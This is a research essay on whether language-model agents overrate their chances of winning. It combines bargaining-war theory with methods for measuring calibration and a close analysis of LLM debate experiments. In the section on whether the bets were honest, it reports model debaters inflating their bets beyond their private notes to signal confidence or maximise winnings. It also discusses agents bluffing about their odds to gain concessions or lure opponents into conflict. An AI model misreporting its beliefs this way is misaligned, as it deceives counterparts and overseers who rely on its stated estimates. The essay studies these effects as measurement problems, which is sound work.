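# Do Language-Model Agents Overrate Their Chances of Winning? Measuring and Correcting Estimates in Contests, Crises and Negotiations

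## What an estimate of winning is, and how an error in it can start a conflict

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses actions as well as words. For example, it might make an offer, play a move, or order a strike in a simulated crisis. When the other side wants the opposite outcome, whether an action makes sense depends partly on the agent's chance of succeeding. The agent's win estimate is the probability it assigns to its own success in a contest, conflict or negotiation. If this estimate is too high, the agent may fight when it should have settled, or hold out for a deal that never comes.

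Psychologists and political scientists developed the terms for this error, and most of the theory about its consequences, by studying people and states. The definitions apply readily to machines, but whether the findings also apply is an empirical question.

### Calibration and three kinds of overconfidence

Calibration is how closely a set of stated probabilities matches how often the predicted events happen. Suppose a chess player says before each of a hundred games that she has a 70% chance of winning. She is well calibrated at that level if she wins about seventy of them, but not if she wins only fifty. Measuring calibration takes many contests because a player with a true 70% chance still fails to win 30% of the time, so the result of one game is almost no evidence.

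People can be bad at estimating probabilities even when accuracy is part of their job. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and found them overwhelmingly overconfident. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. But the officials were judging the present and future state of the world, not their own prospects against an opponent, and someone could be poor at one and decent at the other.

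Moore and Healy showed in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) that researchers had been using "overconfidence" for three different errors, and had been getting contradictory results partly for that reason. Overestimation is believing that one's performance or chance of success is better than it is, as when a debater expects to win seven of her next ten debates and wins five. Overplacement is believing that one is better relative to others than one is, as when a debater ranks himself first in a tournament where half the field is stronger. Overprecision is being too sure that one's belief is right. A football coach is overprecise, whether or not he favours his own team, if he is 90% sure before every match that the margin will be between one and three goals and is right less than half the time. Similarly, when experimenters ask people for ranges they are 90% sure contain a numerical fact,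 such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true value less than half the time.

A single question about a single event cannot separate overestimating one's chance from being too sure of the estimate. Someone who puts 90% on winning and should have put 60% has overestimated her chance and is also too sure of her answer. By Moore and Healy's count, about 74% of studies of overestimation used one-item questions like this ("how likely is it that you got this one right?"). They recommend asking about a set of items, because a person can then be too sure of a low score as well as a high one.

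Winning a contest means doing better than the opponent, so an estimate of winning depends on two judgements, one of oneself and one of the other side. The second is usually less well informed. In an experiment that Moore and Healy cite, students estimated their chances of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the indigenous vegetation of the Amazon. On average they gave themselves a 6% chance. Ignoring ties, the true average has to be 50%, because every pair produces one winner. The students presumably knew how little they knew about Amazonian plants but forgot that their opponents knew just as little.

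Moore and Healy explain this without assuming that people want to flatter or belittle themselves. Suppose someone expected to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz but afterwards feels that she got 1. She knows this feeling is unreliable, so she sensibly adjusts it towards what she expected, perhaps to 2. She has less information about other people, so her guess for them stays closer to 5, perhaps at 3 or 4. If she did get 1, she has overestimated her own score while also believing that she did worse than others. After an easy quiz, she underestimates her score and believes that she did better than others. Similarly, a buyer and a seller in a negotiation each expect a deadline to hurt their own side.

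A researcher who tests an agent only in easy contests could find overplacement, and one who uses only hard contests could find the reverse, but neither result would show that the agent has a fixed trait.

### From a wrong estimate to a fight

A bad estimate of winning can lead to a fight by disrupting bargaining. Fighting brings losses to both sides, so whatever a war ends up deciding, both would have done better to agree on the same result beforehand. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that any account of war between rational leaders has to explain what stops them from finding such a deal.

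In his model, two sides, A and B, want shares of a prize worth V. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, and the sides bear costs cA and cB whoever wins. If A's true chance of winning is p, fighting is worth pV − cA to A and (1 − p)V − cB to B. Neither side will accept a settlement worth less to it than fighting. The bargaining range is the set of settlements that each side believes would leave it better off than fighting. When both sides know p, this range always exists and its width is cA + cB.

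Suppose the prize is worth 100, fighting costs each side 10, and each side's true chance of winning is 50%. Fighting is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each side, so both would accept any split that gives A between 40 and 60.

Now let each side act on its own win estimate, pA for A and pB for B. A holds out for pA·V − cA and B for pB·V − cB. The two demands add up to more than the whole prize, so that no settlement can satisfy both, when

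pA + pB − 1 > (cA + cB) / V.

The left-hand side is how far the sum of the two win estimates exceeds 100%. Any excess is mutual optimism. The right-hand side is the cost of fighting as a share of the prize. It sets how much mutual optimism the two sides can have without it leading to a fight, which in the example is 20 percentage points.

| A's win estimate | B's win estimate | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Shares for A that suit both |
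|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 55% | 55% | 45 | 45 | 45 to 55 |
| 60% | 60% | 50 | 50 | 50 only |
| 65% | 65% | 55 | 55 | none |
| 45% | 80% | 35 | 70 | none |

If each side puts its chance of winning at 65%, together they want 110 out of 100. At 55% each, their optimism only narrows the range of deals both would accept. A side can be too optimistic without expecting to win, as the last row shows. Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), point out that the estimates need only be inconsistent with each other. If B really has an 80% chance, B's estimate is correct, and A's overestimate causes the breakdown even though A expects to lose.

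The cushion also shrinks as the costs of fighting fall. If fighting costs each side 2 instead of 10, no deal is acceptable to both when each puts its chance of winning at 53%. In a game where fighting costs nothing, there is no cushion.

Such an error can start a conflict even when neither side is hostile. Each side asks only for what it thinks it could win by fighting, minus what it would lose in the fight, and would gladly settle if it knew the true odds. Fearon's historical example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. These estimates add up to more than 100%, almost entirely because Russia overrated its chances. The Tsar and his advisers were not eager to fight, since they saw an Asian war as a costly diversion, and most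 historians who have studied the case agree that the Japanese government was willing to compromise. Russia refused to make real concessions because it thought Japan was too weak to dare attack.

The model assumes that both sides are neutral or averse to risk (aversion widens the range of deals both would accept), and that they can divide the prize or compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. Fearon also describes ways war can start when neither side is wrong about the odds. One side may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep to a deal once it has grown stronger. Or two states may agree on who would win while one misjudges how much the other is prepared to suffer over the issue. So a fight between agents is not by itself evidence that either misjudged its chance of winning.

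### Bias and private information

Fearon lists three reasons why two sides might disagree about who would win. Leaders may be emotionally committed to a flattering view of their own forces. War is complicated, so analysts with the same facts may reach different answers. And each side may know things that the other doesn't, such as its own plans or the quality of its troops. Only the third reason is compatible with full rationality in the strict sense, under which rational people with the same information must reach the same probabilities.

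A dice game from Fey and Ramsay shows how private information differs from bias. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own, and the higher number wins. Suppose Alice rolls a 6 and Bob a 5. Judging only from their own dice, Alice puts her chance of winning at 5 in 6, or about 83%, and Bob puts his at 4 in 6, or about 67%. Their estimates add up to 150%, but neither has made a mistake, since players who roll a 6 do win five times in six. Over all possible rolls, each player's estimate averages about 42%, which is how often each of them wins, with ties making up the rest. Private information can push the sum above 100% on a particular roll, but not on average, so bias can be detected by comparing players' average estimates with how often they win.

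Fey and Ramsay instead used the game to argue that private information cannot produce a war between rational opponents. Let Alice and Bob decide, after looking, whether to play for a stake, where each pays a small fee if both agree. Suppose each is at first willing to play with a 4, 5 or 6. If Alice has a 4, she knows that Bob would not agree with less than a 4, so she can at best tie. She therefore declines, and so does Bob with a 4. The same reasoning then rules out playing with a 5. Only 6s are left, and two players with 6s would tie and still pay the fee, so nobody plays. A rational player treats the opponent's willingness to fight as evidence that her own chances are worse. Fey and Ramsay extend the result to some players who process information imperfectly.

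The argument depends on either player being able to call the contest off. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that in a real crisis nobody can impose peace on an opponent who prefers war to the terms. In the model they defend, one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to an opponent whose strength it doesn't know. In an example with the same prize of 100 and costs of 10, the opponent has a 70% chance of winning if strong and 40% if weak, and the proposer considers the two equally likely. A strong opponent will accept no less than 60, and a weak one no less than 30. Offering 60 guarantees peace and leaves the proposer with 40. Offering 30 leaves it with 70 if the opponent is weak, but leads to a war worth 30 − 10 = 20 to the proposer if the opponent is strong. The average is 45, so a rational proposer offers 30, and war follows half the time.

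In that war, the proposer puts its chance of winning at 45% and the strong opponent puts its own at 70%. These add up to 15 points more than 100%, which is within the 20-point cushion, so a deal giving the opponent between 60 and 65 would have suited both. The inequality marks the point beyond which no deal is possible, but fights can start well before it because a moderately optimistic side will risk a low offer.

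Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, later studied crises in which either side can start a war alone. They found that mutual optimism is never necessary for war in these crises, and sometimes isn't sufficient. In one of their examples, both sides are pessimistic and still fight. Each country has a one in three chance of having a hidden weakness, and the status quo is worth 50 to each. A country without the weakness wins 55% of the time on average. War costs it 10, so fighting is worth 45 and it should prefer peace. But suppose it expects every country without the weakness to attack. Its own decision then matters only if the other side has held back, and only weak countries hold back. Its chance of beating a weak country is 65%, which makes fighting worth 55, so it attacks. The same game also has a solution in which nobody attacks. Across their models,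 the possibility that one side is optimistic is enough to create some risk of war.

I would not read this dispute as a reason to stop worrying about win estimates.

The dispute hardly applies to a biased agent, because the dice argument holds only for players who learn from an opponent's readiness to fight. Slantchev and Tarar observe that someone who is convinced of his own superiority, and thinks the other side cannot see it, will not change his mind whatever the other side does.

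Sharing information should shrink a disagreement that comes from private information, but it does little to correct bias. Sharing is also difficult, because a weak side has good reason to claim strength, so a rational opponent discounts claims that a weak side could make as easily as a strong one. If Japan had announced in 1904 that its army was good, the Russians would have had no reason to believe it. For the same reason, a win estimate that an agent states in front of its opponent may be a bargaining move rather than the estimate it would act on.

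### Evidence from people

Testing any of this on real wars is difficult because nobody can observe what the leaders believed. David Lindsey got around this by studying all squadron-level British naval battles from 1650 to 1833 (the abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles*, 2019). In some battles either admiral could have avoided fighting by sailing away, and in others only one could. If admirals avoid fights they expect to lose, a visibly weaker fleet that can leave will leave, so the battles that both sides accept should be hard to predict from visible strength. Lindsey found that visible strength was substantially less predictive where both sides could have left.

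That fits mutual optimism, but the evidence is indirect. The study contains no win estimates, so we can't tell from it whether an admiral overrated his fleet or knew something good about it. The battles also pose a problem for the dice argument, because they happened even though either side could call them off. The admirals may have failed to draw the inference, or they may have had reasons to fight that the model leaves out.

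In experiments, researchers can at least ask people what they expect. In *Overconfidence in Wargames*, Johnson and colleagues (2006) had people play political leaders resolving a dispute in networked wargames, and asked them to predict their rank among the 200 players. Players who went on to launch unprovoked attacks had predicted 60th place on average, while those who avoided war had predicted 75th. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100th, so both groups ranked themselves too high, the attackers more so. The players who expected to do best tended to do worst. A follow-up paper, *Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012), notes that only the men in the earlier study were overconfident.

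This is the closest human parallel to the question about agents, but it has two weaknesses. First, a player's predicted rank among 200 people measures overplacement within a group, not the probability of beating a particular opponent. Second, the experimenters did not assign confidence at random. Aggressiveness could lead a player both to predict a high rank and to attack, in which case correcting the prediction would not prevent the attack.

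The follow-up addressed a different concern, that people in a wargame may attack because they are playing to win. Johnson and colleagues gave 130 men, mostly students, three written crises to handle as US president: a hijacked airliner, a resurgent Taliban in Afghanistan and a possible coup in Latin America. For each, the men chose some form of concession, negotiation or military attack, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely their choice was to succeed. Ratings were higher for more aggressive choices. But the men were rating a policy they had already picked, so some of their confidence may have come from having chosen it. It was also impossible to tell whether the ratings were too high, because the crises were invented and had no true odds of success for comparison.

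## Choosing the true odds, the questions and the scores

To test whether a language-model agent overrates its chances, an experimenter needs a contest where they know, or can find out, how likely the agent is to win. They also have to choose how to ask for the estimate and how to score the answers. Any of these choices can make an accurate agent look overconfident, or an overconfident agent look accurate.

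### Where the true odds come from

The easiest way to find the true odds is to use symmetry. In self-play, two copies of one model compete, so their chances of winning average 50% (counting a draw as half a win). If their estimates average 65%, they are 15 points too high on average, and the experimenter can tell this without deciding who won. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) used this benchmark in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, where models debated copies of themselves. Both sides wrote each speech at the same time so that neither gained from going first. In games with alternating moves, one side may have an edge, so the experimenter has to ask both sides, whose chances still average 50%. The same holds halfway through a game, when one copy is ahead by as much as the other is behind.

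Self-play cannot show whether an agent can tell a strong opponent from a weak one, because the opponent never varies. The agent also has to know that it faces an equal, since an agent that knows nothing about its opponent could reasonably believe that it is better than most. But if it is told that its chance is 50%, the test mostly measures whether it repeats that number.

When two different models compete, their chances of winning may be unequal but still add up to 100%. Estimates of 80% and 70% are therefore a combined 50 points too high, whoever wins. The sum does not show which estimate is wrong. The first may be exactly right, in which case the second should have been 20%. A sum of 100% does not prove that either estimate is accurate, since the models could estimate 80% and 20% when their true chances are 20% and 80%. If a third of games end in a draw, accurate estimates of winning outright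 add up to 67% instead.

Because players may have private information, as in the dice game, this check needs an average over many contests, including every contest the experimenter set up and not only those the agents chose to fight. Suppose someone records the dice games only when both players roll a 4 or higher. Judging from their own dice, those players put their chances at 67% on average, but each player wins only a third of these games and ties another third. The players judged their chances correctly, and the gap arises only because of which games were recorded.

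Playing a contest many times and counting wins works for any pair of opponents and produces the outcomes that most scores require. The method takes a lot of games and needs a clear winner, which a program can determine in chess but which requires judges in a debate.

For opponents that have rarely or never met, the experimenter can convert ratings into odds. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player A with rating R_A beats a player B with rating R_B with probability

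P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

A gap of 100 Elo points gives the stronger player about a 64% chance of winning, 200 points about 76%, and 400 points about 91%, or odds of 10 to 1. Elo is based on the Bradley-Terry model, in which each player has a strength s and A beats B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). Setting s = 10^(R/400), where R is a player's rating, gives the Elo formula. *The Token Games* (2026), a series of puzzle duels between models, and *ArtifactArena* (2026), a tournament between things built by models, both use Bradley-Terry strengths on the Elo scale.

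A rating reduces each player's strength to a single number, which can badly misstate the odds between two particular players. In *CHSM8* (2026), a study of chess-playing models, one model earned a rating of 1890 from games against the chess engine Stockfish, which the researchers had set to make deliberate mistakes. Two rivals earned 2001 and 2021 against the same engine. By the rating formula, the first model should have scored about 35% and 32% against them, but it scored 57.5% and 56.1%. If the model had put its chances at 57%, it would have been about right, but the ratings would have made it look more than 20 percentage points too confident. Ratings based on games against many opponents are safer, and a few direct matches are worth playing as a check.

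A rating also gives a player's expected score, which differs from the chance of winning because a draw counts as half a win. A chess player with an expected score of 50% might win 20% of games, draw 60% and lose 20%.

### When and how to ask

The estimate an agent holds before it commits itself is the one that matters for the decision whether to fight. Later estimates test whether it notices that it is losing. The same model can look overconfident or underconfident depending on when it is asked. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether a coding attempt by the same model would succeed, using the same 100 tasks at each stage and no competitors. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% halfway and 17% at three-quarters, when the true success rate was 27%. It was therefore 31 points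 too high at the first stage and 10 points too low at the last. Its confidence fell slightly more on the attempts that succeeded, so it had not learned which attempts were failing.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, found a similar problem with early estimates in five open-weight models doing long web searches. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well at the end of a search, but halfway through it was little better than guessing, partly because the agents kept abandoning one line of search for another. Early estimates would presumably become outdated faster against an opponent.

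Researchers must also decide whether the opponent sees an agent's estimate. Prasad and Nguyen found that this made almost no difference in self-play, where opening estimates averaged 64.1% when private and 63.5% when both debaters could see them. But their debaters had little reason to bluff, because the opponent could not concede or offer a settlement. In a negotiation, appearing confident might help an agent get a better deal, so the private estimate is the safer default. Researchers can measure bluffing by also running a condition in which the opponent sees the estimate.

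An agent loses nothing by exaggerating a percentage, which is an argument for asking it to bet instead. A bet that gains 2 points if an event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't is worth taking if the chance is above one in three. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models such bets, along with instructions that had the same break-even point but no betting language. Some cases came from Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to act when the action was a bet, so betting would make them look less confident than their percentages. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models, where one stated percentage also predicted decisions over 90% as well as the answers to all the other questions combined. A plain percentage is therefore a reasonable default for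 strong models, though none of these questions concerned the model's own chance of winning.

The size of a stake is harder to interpret. It does not convert directly into a percentage, because a cautious bettor and a bold one can stake different amounts on the same belief. Stakes still ranked predictions well in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), where three models bet fictional coins at even odds on whether other models had answered maths and logic questions correctly. Bets of 1,000 coins or less were right 74% of the time, and bets of 40,000 or more were right 99% of the time.

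The experimenter must also choose whether to ask for the estimate in the same response as the move or in a separate call. An agent that has just argued for a move may give an estimate that fits the argument. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested the effect of separating answers from estimates on exam questions, using models from 2024. GPT-4o either answered ten questions and estimated how many it had got right, or estimated how many it could answer without answering any. Separating the two tasks cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 31 points to 16 on expert-level chemistry and from 32 to 21 on expert-level physics. On high-school physics, the gap grew from 13 to 15.

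Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, found a change in the same direction in Regent Chess, a variant in which each player secretly chooses the piece that their opponent must capture. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was asked which piece its opponent had chosen. When the model gave its move and its belief together, its error score was 0.053 worse than if it had treated every piece as equally likely. In a rebuilt set-up with separate calls, run on the same day, the score was only 0.010 worse. Five other features also changed, including the model's thinking setting, so separating the calls may explain only part of the improvement. The answer format also mattered, since listing the pieces in a different order in pilot tests changed the probabilities the model gave them.

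A separate call may elicit a different belief from the one behind the move. Smolin and Wilder had two models repeatedly reason about the same case and then give a probability. About half of the variation in the answers came from which reasoning the model happened to write before answering. One solution is to copy the agent's whole context at the moment of decision, then ask one copy for the move and the other for the estimate. The experimenter can also repeat the question and average the answers, as in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), where the prompt gives the evidence and leaves out all actions and payoffs.

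Small changes of wording may matter less. In *Look It Up* (2025), two phrasings of a confidence question got closely correlated answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet (correlations of 0.84 to 0.88). But the correlation would be just as high if one phrasing had added ten points to every answer. Larger changes can matter a lot. When Kaddour and colleagues told models to look for bugs before estimating, the average calibration gap for GPT-5.2-Codex fell from 42 points to 30. The instruction lowered its estimates for good and bad code about equally, so subtracting a constant from the original estimates would have worked at least as well.

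Instead of asking a model how confident it is, researchers can read the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. That probability depends even more on the set-up. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five small open models fixed and changed only the preceding text. The average probability of the same answers rose from 15% to 73%. The probabilities were below the model's accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset when the prompt was a bare question, and above it in all 20 when the prompt asked for a guess and a confidence rating.

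### Scoring the answers

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose both sides put their chance of winning at 75% in a series of even contests. In each contest, the winner's score is (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 and the loser's is (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625, for an average of 0.3125. If both say 50%, each scores 0.25 whoever wins.

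More generally, an agent that says p when its true chance is q has an expected score of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The second term is zero only when p equals q, so the agent does best by reporting its true probability. Statisticians call a formula with this property a proper scoring rule. The first term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. It is 0.25 in an even contest but only 0.09 when the true chance is 90%, so scores from different match-ups are not comparable. An agent that reports 75% when the true chance is 90% scores about 0.11, much better than the 0.25 a perfect forecaster scores in even contests. Squaring also makes moderate errors look tiny. If both sides of an even contest report 60%, they score 0.26, only 0.01 worse than perfect forecasters.

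Expected calibration error (ECE) is closer to the everyday meaning of overconfidence. The experimenter sorts estimates into bands, usually ten, and compares the average estimate in each band with the win rate there:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |win rate_b − mean estimate_b|,

where n_b is the number of estimates in band b and N is the total. When everyone says 75% and half of them win, ECE is 0.25. It would also be 0.25 if everyone said 25%, because the formula drops the sign, so a report on overestimation should also give the mean estimate minus the win rate. And luck inflates ECE in small samples. A perfectly calibrated agent with 100 contests spread evenly over ten bands would typically show an ECE of about 0.10.

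A reliability diagram plots the same bands, with the average estimate along the bottom and the win rate up the side. Accurate estimates lie on the diagonal and overestimates lie below it. The diagram shows whether estimates are too high or too low and in which bands, for example only in those above 80%.

None of this measures whether an agent knows which contests it will win. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen win had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen loss, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and giving every win a higher estimate than every loss gives 1. Only the order matters, so adding 20 percentage points to every estimate leaves AUROC unchanged.

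The table compares five agents. Each plays half its matches against a weak opponent, which it beats 80% of the time, and half against a strong one, which it beats 20% of the time.

| Estimate against weak / strong opponent | Mean estimate minus win rate | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 75% / 75% | +25 points | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
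| 95% / 35% | +15 points | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 20% / 80% | 0 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The agent that says 95% and 35% overrates itself in every match, yet it has a better Brier score than the one that always says 50%, because it gives the higher estimate against the weaker opponent. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects by writing the Brier score as calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term that depends only on the overall win rate. Resolution is how far the win rates in different bands of estimates differ from the overall win rate. For this agent, the score is 0.0225 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.1825.

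An agent that always says 50% has perfect calibration in this test, but it could still end up in needless fights, a risk that a calibration score alone would not show. The strong opponent correctly puts its own chance at 80%, so the two estimates add up to 130%. That is 30 points over 100%, which exceeds the 20-point cushion in the earlier bargaining example.

### How many contests it takes

For a win rate w measured over n independent games, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(w(1 − w) / n). Near 50%, the margin is about 10 points either way with 100 games, 5 with 385, and 2 with 2,400. If an agent estimates its chance of winning at 58% and wins 50 games out of 100, luck could explain the difference. Dividing the games into bands widens the margin, so 385 games spread evenly over ten bands give a margin of about 16 points in each.

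Self-play needs fewer contests because the true average chance of winning is known, so only the spread of the estimates adds uncertainty. Prasad and Nguyen's 120 private opening estimates from self-play had a standard deviation of about 15 points, which would give their average a margin of error of less than 3 points if the estimates were independent. The actual margin is probably wider, because the estimates came from only ten models and six debate topics.

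All estimates from one game, including those from opposite sides, depend on the same result, so they don't count as separate contests. Joshi therefore calculated margins of error by resampling whole games. Measuring discrimination also requires a large sample. With 100 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.62 for the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex made before each attempt, with a 95% interval from 0.50 (no better than chance) to 0.75 (fairly good).

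### What pushes the result up or down

Even a large test can give the wrong answer. The usual problems have predictable directions:

- Instructions to sound confident push estimates up. A model told to play a determined general may state the general's confidence rather than its own. Xu and colleagues found that models gave higher confidence in the role of an expert and lower confidence in the role of a layman, with similar accuracy in both, so a timid role pushes the other way. Asking the same question without the role shows how much it matters.
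- Bluffing usually pushes visible estimates up, because looking strong can win concessions. An agent that wanted to lure its opponent into a fight would understate its chances instead.
- Unreliable judges pull win rates towards 50%. If judges pick the wrong winner at random in a fifth of debates, a debater that deserves to win 80% of them wins 68%, and an accurate estimate looks 12 points too high. For a debater that deserves to win 20%, an accurate estimate looks 12 points too low. Prasad and Nguyen's panel of six model judges was unanimous in only 38.3% of debates, and they did not base their main findings on its verdicts.
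- An advantage for one side distorts results in both directions. The same panel gave the side opposing the motion 71.7% of its debates. With those judges, an opposing debater that says 70% is about right but looks 20 points too high against a 50% benchmark. A proposing debater that says 50% looks accurate and is 22 points too high. Asking both sides equally often makes these errors cancel in the average.
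- Round-number answers tend to push estimates up. Rounding has no direction of its own, but the favourite numbers are high. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence in answers to factual and maths questions, and each model's three commonest numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro said exactly 100 for 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative answers than one from 0 to 100.
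- An average of 50% can hide large errors in both directions, which makes an agent look better than it is. One that says 90% in half of its even contests and 10% in the rest averages 50%, with a Brier score of 0.41. Averaging over models has the same effect. When Prasad and Nguyen told debaters that their chance was exactly 50%, the opening estimates averaged 50.0%, but the averages for single models ran from 36% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for GPT-4o-mini.

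## Measuring in debates and head-to-head comparisons

The most direct measurements of win estimates come from debates run by Prasad and Nguyen. Between February and May 2025, they had ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and QwQ-32B, argue six policy motions. One motion was that US voters should be able to recall state governors, and another was that G20 countries should join a single carbon market. Each debater wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, it placed a bet from 0 to 100, meant to represent its percentage chance of winning, and explained the bet in a private note.

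The researchers ran 60 debates in each of four conditions. In one, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself and knew it. The debaters received no further information in one of these three conditions, learned that their chance of winning was exactly 50% in another, and could see their opponent's bets in the third.

| Condition | Opening bet | Rebuttal bet | Closing bet | Both closing bets above 50% | Both closing bets above 75% |
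|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 100% of debates | 61.7% of debates |
| Self-play | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 95.0% | 35.0% |
| Self-play, told the odds are 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 61.7% | 0% |
| Self-play, bets visible to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 93.3% | 33.3% |

Each debate has one winner, so accurate bets would average 50% at every stage. When different models debated each other, their opening bets were on average 23 points too high and their closing bets 33 points too high. The two sides' estimates added up to about 146% at the start and 167% at the end, exceeding 100% by far more than the 20-point cushion in the earlier bargaining example. In every one of these debates, both sides ended up betting that they would probably win.

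Confidence varied widely between models. In ordinary self-play, opening bets averaged 77% for a small DeepSeek model but only 56% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 55% for DeepSeek's main chat model and 43% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most models became more confident as the debate went on. Against other models, Gemma 3 27B rose from 68% to 88%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed at about 65%. Prasad and Nguyen found no link between overconfidence and a model's size, its benchmark scores or whether it was a reasoning model, though ten models are too few to rule one out.

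It is unclear whether the debaters with visible bets were told that the odds were 50%. According to the paper's main text, they were not, but the prompt printed in the appendix includes the odds. Their opening bets were almost the same as in ordinary self-play, which suggests that the main text is right. If the appendix is right, making the bets visible raised opening bets by 13.5 points, from 50.0% to 63.5%.

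Human debaters also overrate their chances. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study by Jonathan Meer and Edward Van Wesep, in which US college debaters put their chances at 65% on average. The human estimates had a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for the models' opening bets in debates between different models. Prasad and Nguyen take this to mean that people adjust their estimates to the circumstances more than models do. But the models placed their opening bets before reading anything from their opponents, so they had little to adjust to. We would also need to compare the human estimates with the debate results to know whether they varied because of real differences between debates or because they were erratic.

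### Were the bets honest estimates?

The betting rules did not reward debaters for betting their true probability of winning, as a proper scoring rule would. Each debater started with 100 tokens. A winner received its own bet and its opponent's, and a loser gave up its bet. This could mean that the winner gets its own bet back and takes the opponent's, in which case a larger bet only increases what a debater can lose, and the best bet is zero. If the winner also gains an amount equal to its own bet, any debater with a chance above 50% should bet everything.

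Some debaters bet strategically. One wrote that the debate was "very close" but that it would bet somewhat more than 50 to show its confidence. Another expected its copy to bet a lot and decided to bet the maximum "to get the max dividend".

Prasad and Nguyen had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare bets with the private notes to see how common this was. It classed 11.6% of the bets in ordinary self-play as higher than the note justified, and 2.3% as lower. Even if every high bet was 30 points too high, together they would have raised the average by only 3.5 points. In debates between different models, where the bets were most inflated, it classed 3.1% as too high. This check is rough, because about half of the self-play notes (and more of the others) contained no number, so Gemini had to guess one from the wording. Still, deliberate overbetting looks like a small part of the gap.

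Another possibility is that the models had no precise estimate and gave a number that roughly meant "probably". Prasad and Nguyen note that people tend to take that word to mean about 70%, which is close to the 73% average between different models. This would explain a high opening bet better than the later rise.

### Why the average should not have risen

A debater can have a good reason to become more confident during a debate, such as a weak reply from its opponent. But if it already expects to end the debate more confident, it should raise its estimate now.

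Suppose a debater puts its chance at 60% before reading the opponent's rebuttal, and thinks the rebuttal is equally likely to be weak or strong. A weak one would raise its estimate to 80%. A strong one must then lower it to 40%, because the average of 80 and 40 is 60. If the debater thought that even a strong rebuttal would leave it at 60%, its later estimate would average 70%, and it ought to say 70% already. In general,

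P(win) = Σ P(e) × P(win | e),

where e stands for each thing the debater might see next. The left-hand side is its present estimate, and the right-hand side is the average of its possible later estimates, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. The two have to be equal.

This rule concerns what a debater expects, so an average rise across many debates proves an error only if we also know something about the true odds. A player who wins 80% of her games but starts each one by estimating 50% will tend to raise her estimate as the game goes her way, and will be right to do so. The debaters, by contrast, started with bets that were too high on average. A sensible reading of the debate should on average have brought those bets down towards 50%, but they rose further.

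The debaters who knew the odds provide a cleaner test, because their opening bets averaged 50.0%, which was correct. By the end they averaged 57.1%. Some of that rise was a correction, since Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max opened too low, at 36% and 43%, and finished at 54% and 62%. The other eight models rose by 4.4 points on average, from 52.6% to 56.9%, though o3-mini and QwQ-32B ended where they had started, at about 50%. Most of the models drifted even when they knew the odds, but by much less than the headline figure for ordinary self-play.

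One objection to this reasoning is that the two sides had different information when they bet. Each debater bet after finishing its own speech for the round but before reading the other side's, so a debater that had just written an excellent rebuttal had private evidence that it was ahead. As in the dice game, this could push the sum of the two estimates above 100% in a particular debate without either side being at fault. It should not do so on average, because a debater that had written a poor speech should have lowered its estimate.

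The debaters' bets kept rising even as the speeches they had seen became more evenly balanced between the two sides. A debater had seen one speech of its own and none of its opponent's at the opening bet, two and one at the rebuttal bet, and three and two at the closing bet. If the debaters had bet too high because they forgot about the speech they hadn't seen, their bets should have become less inflated over time.

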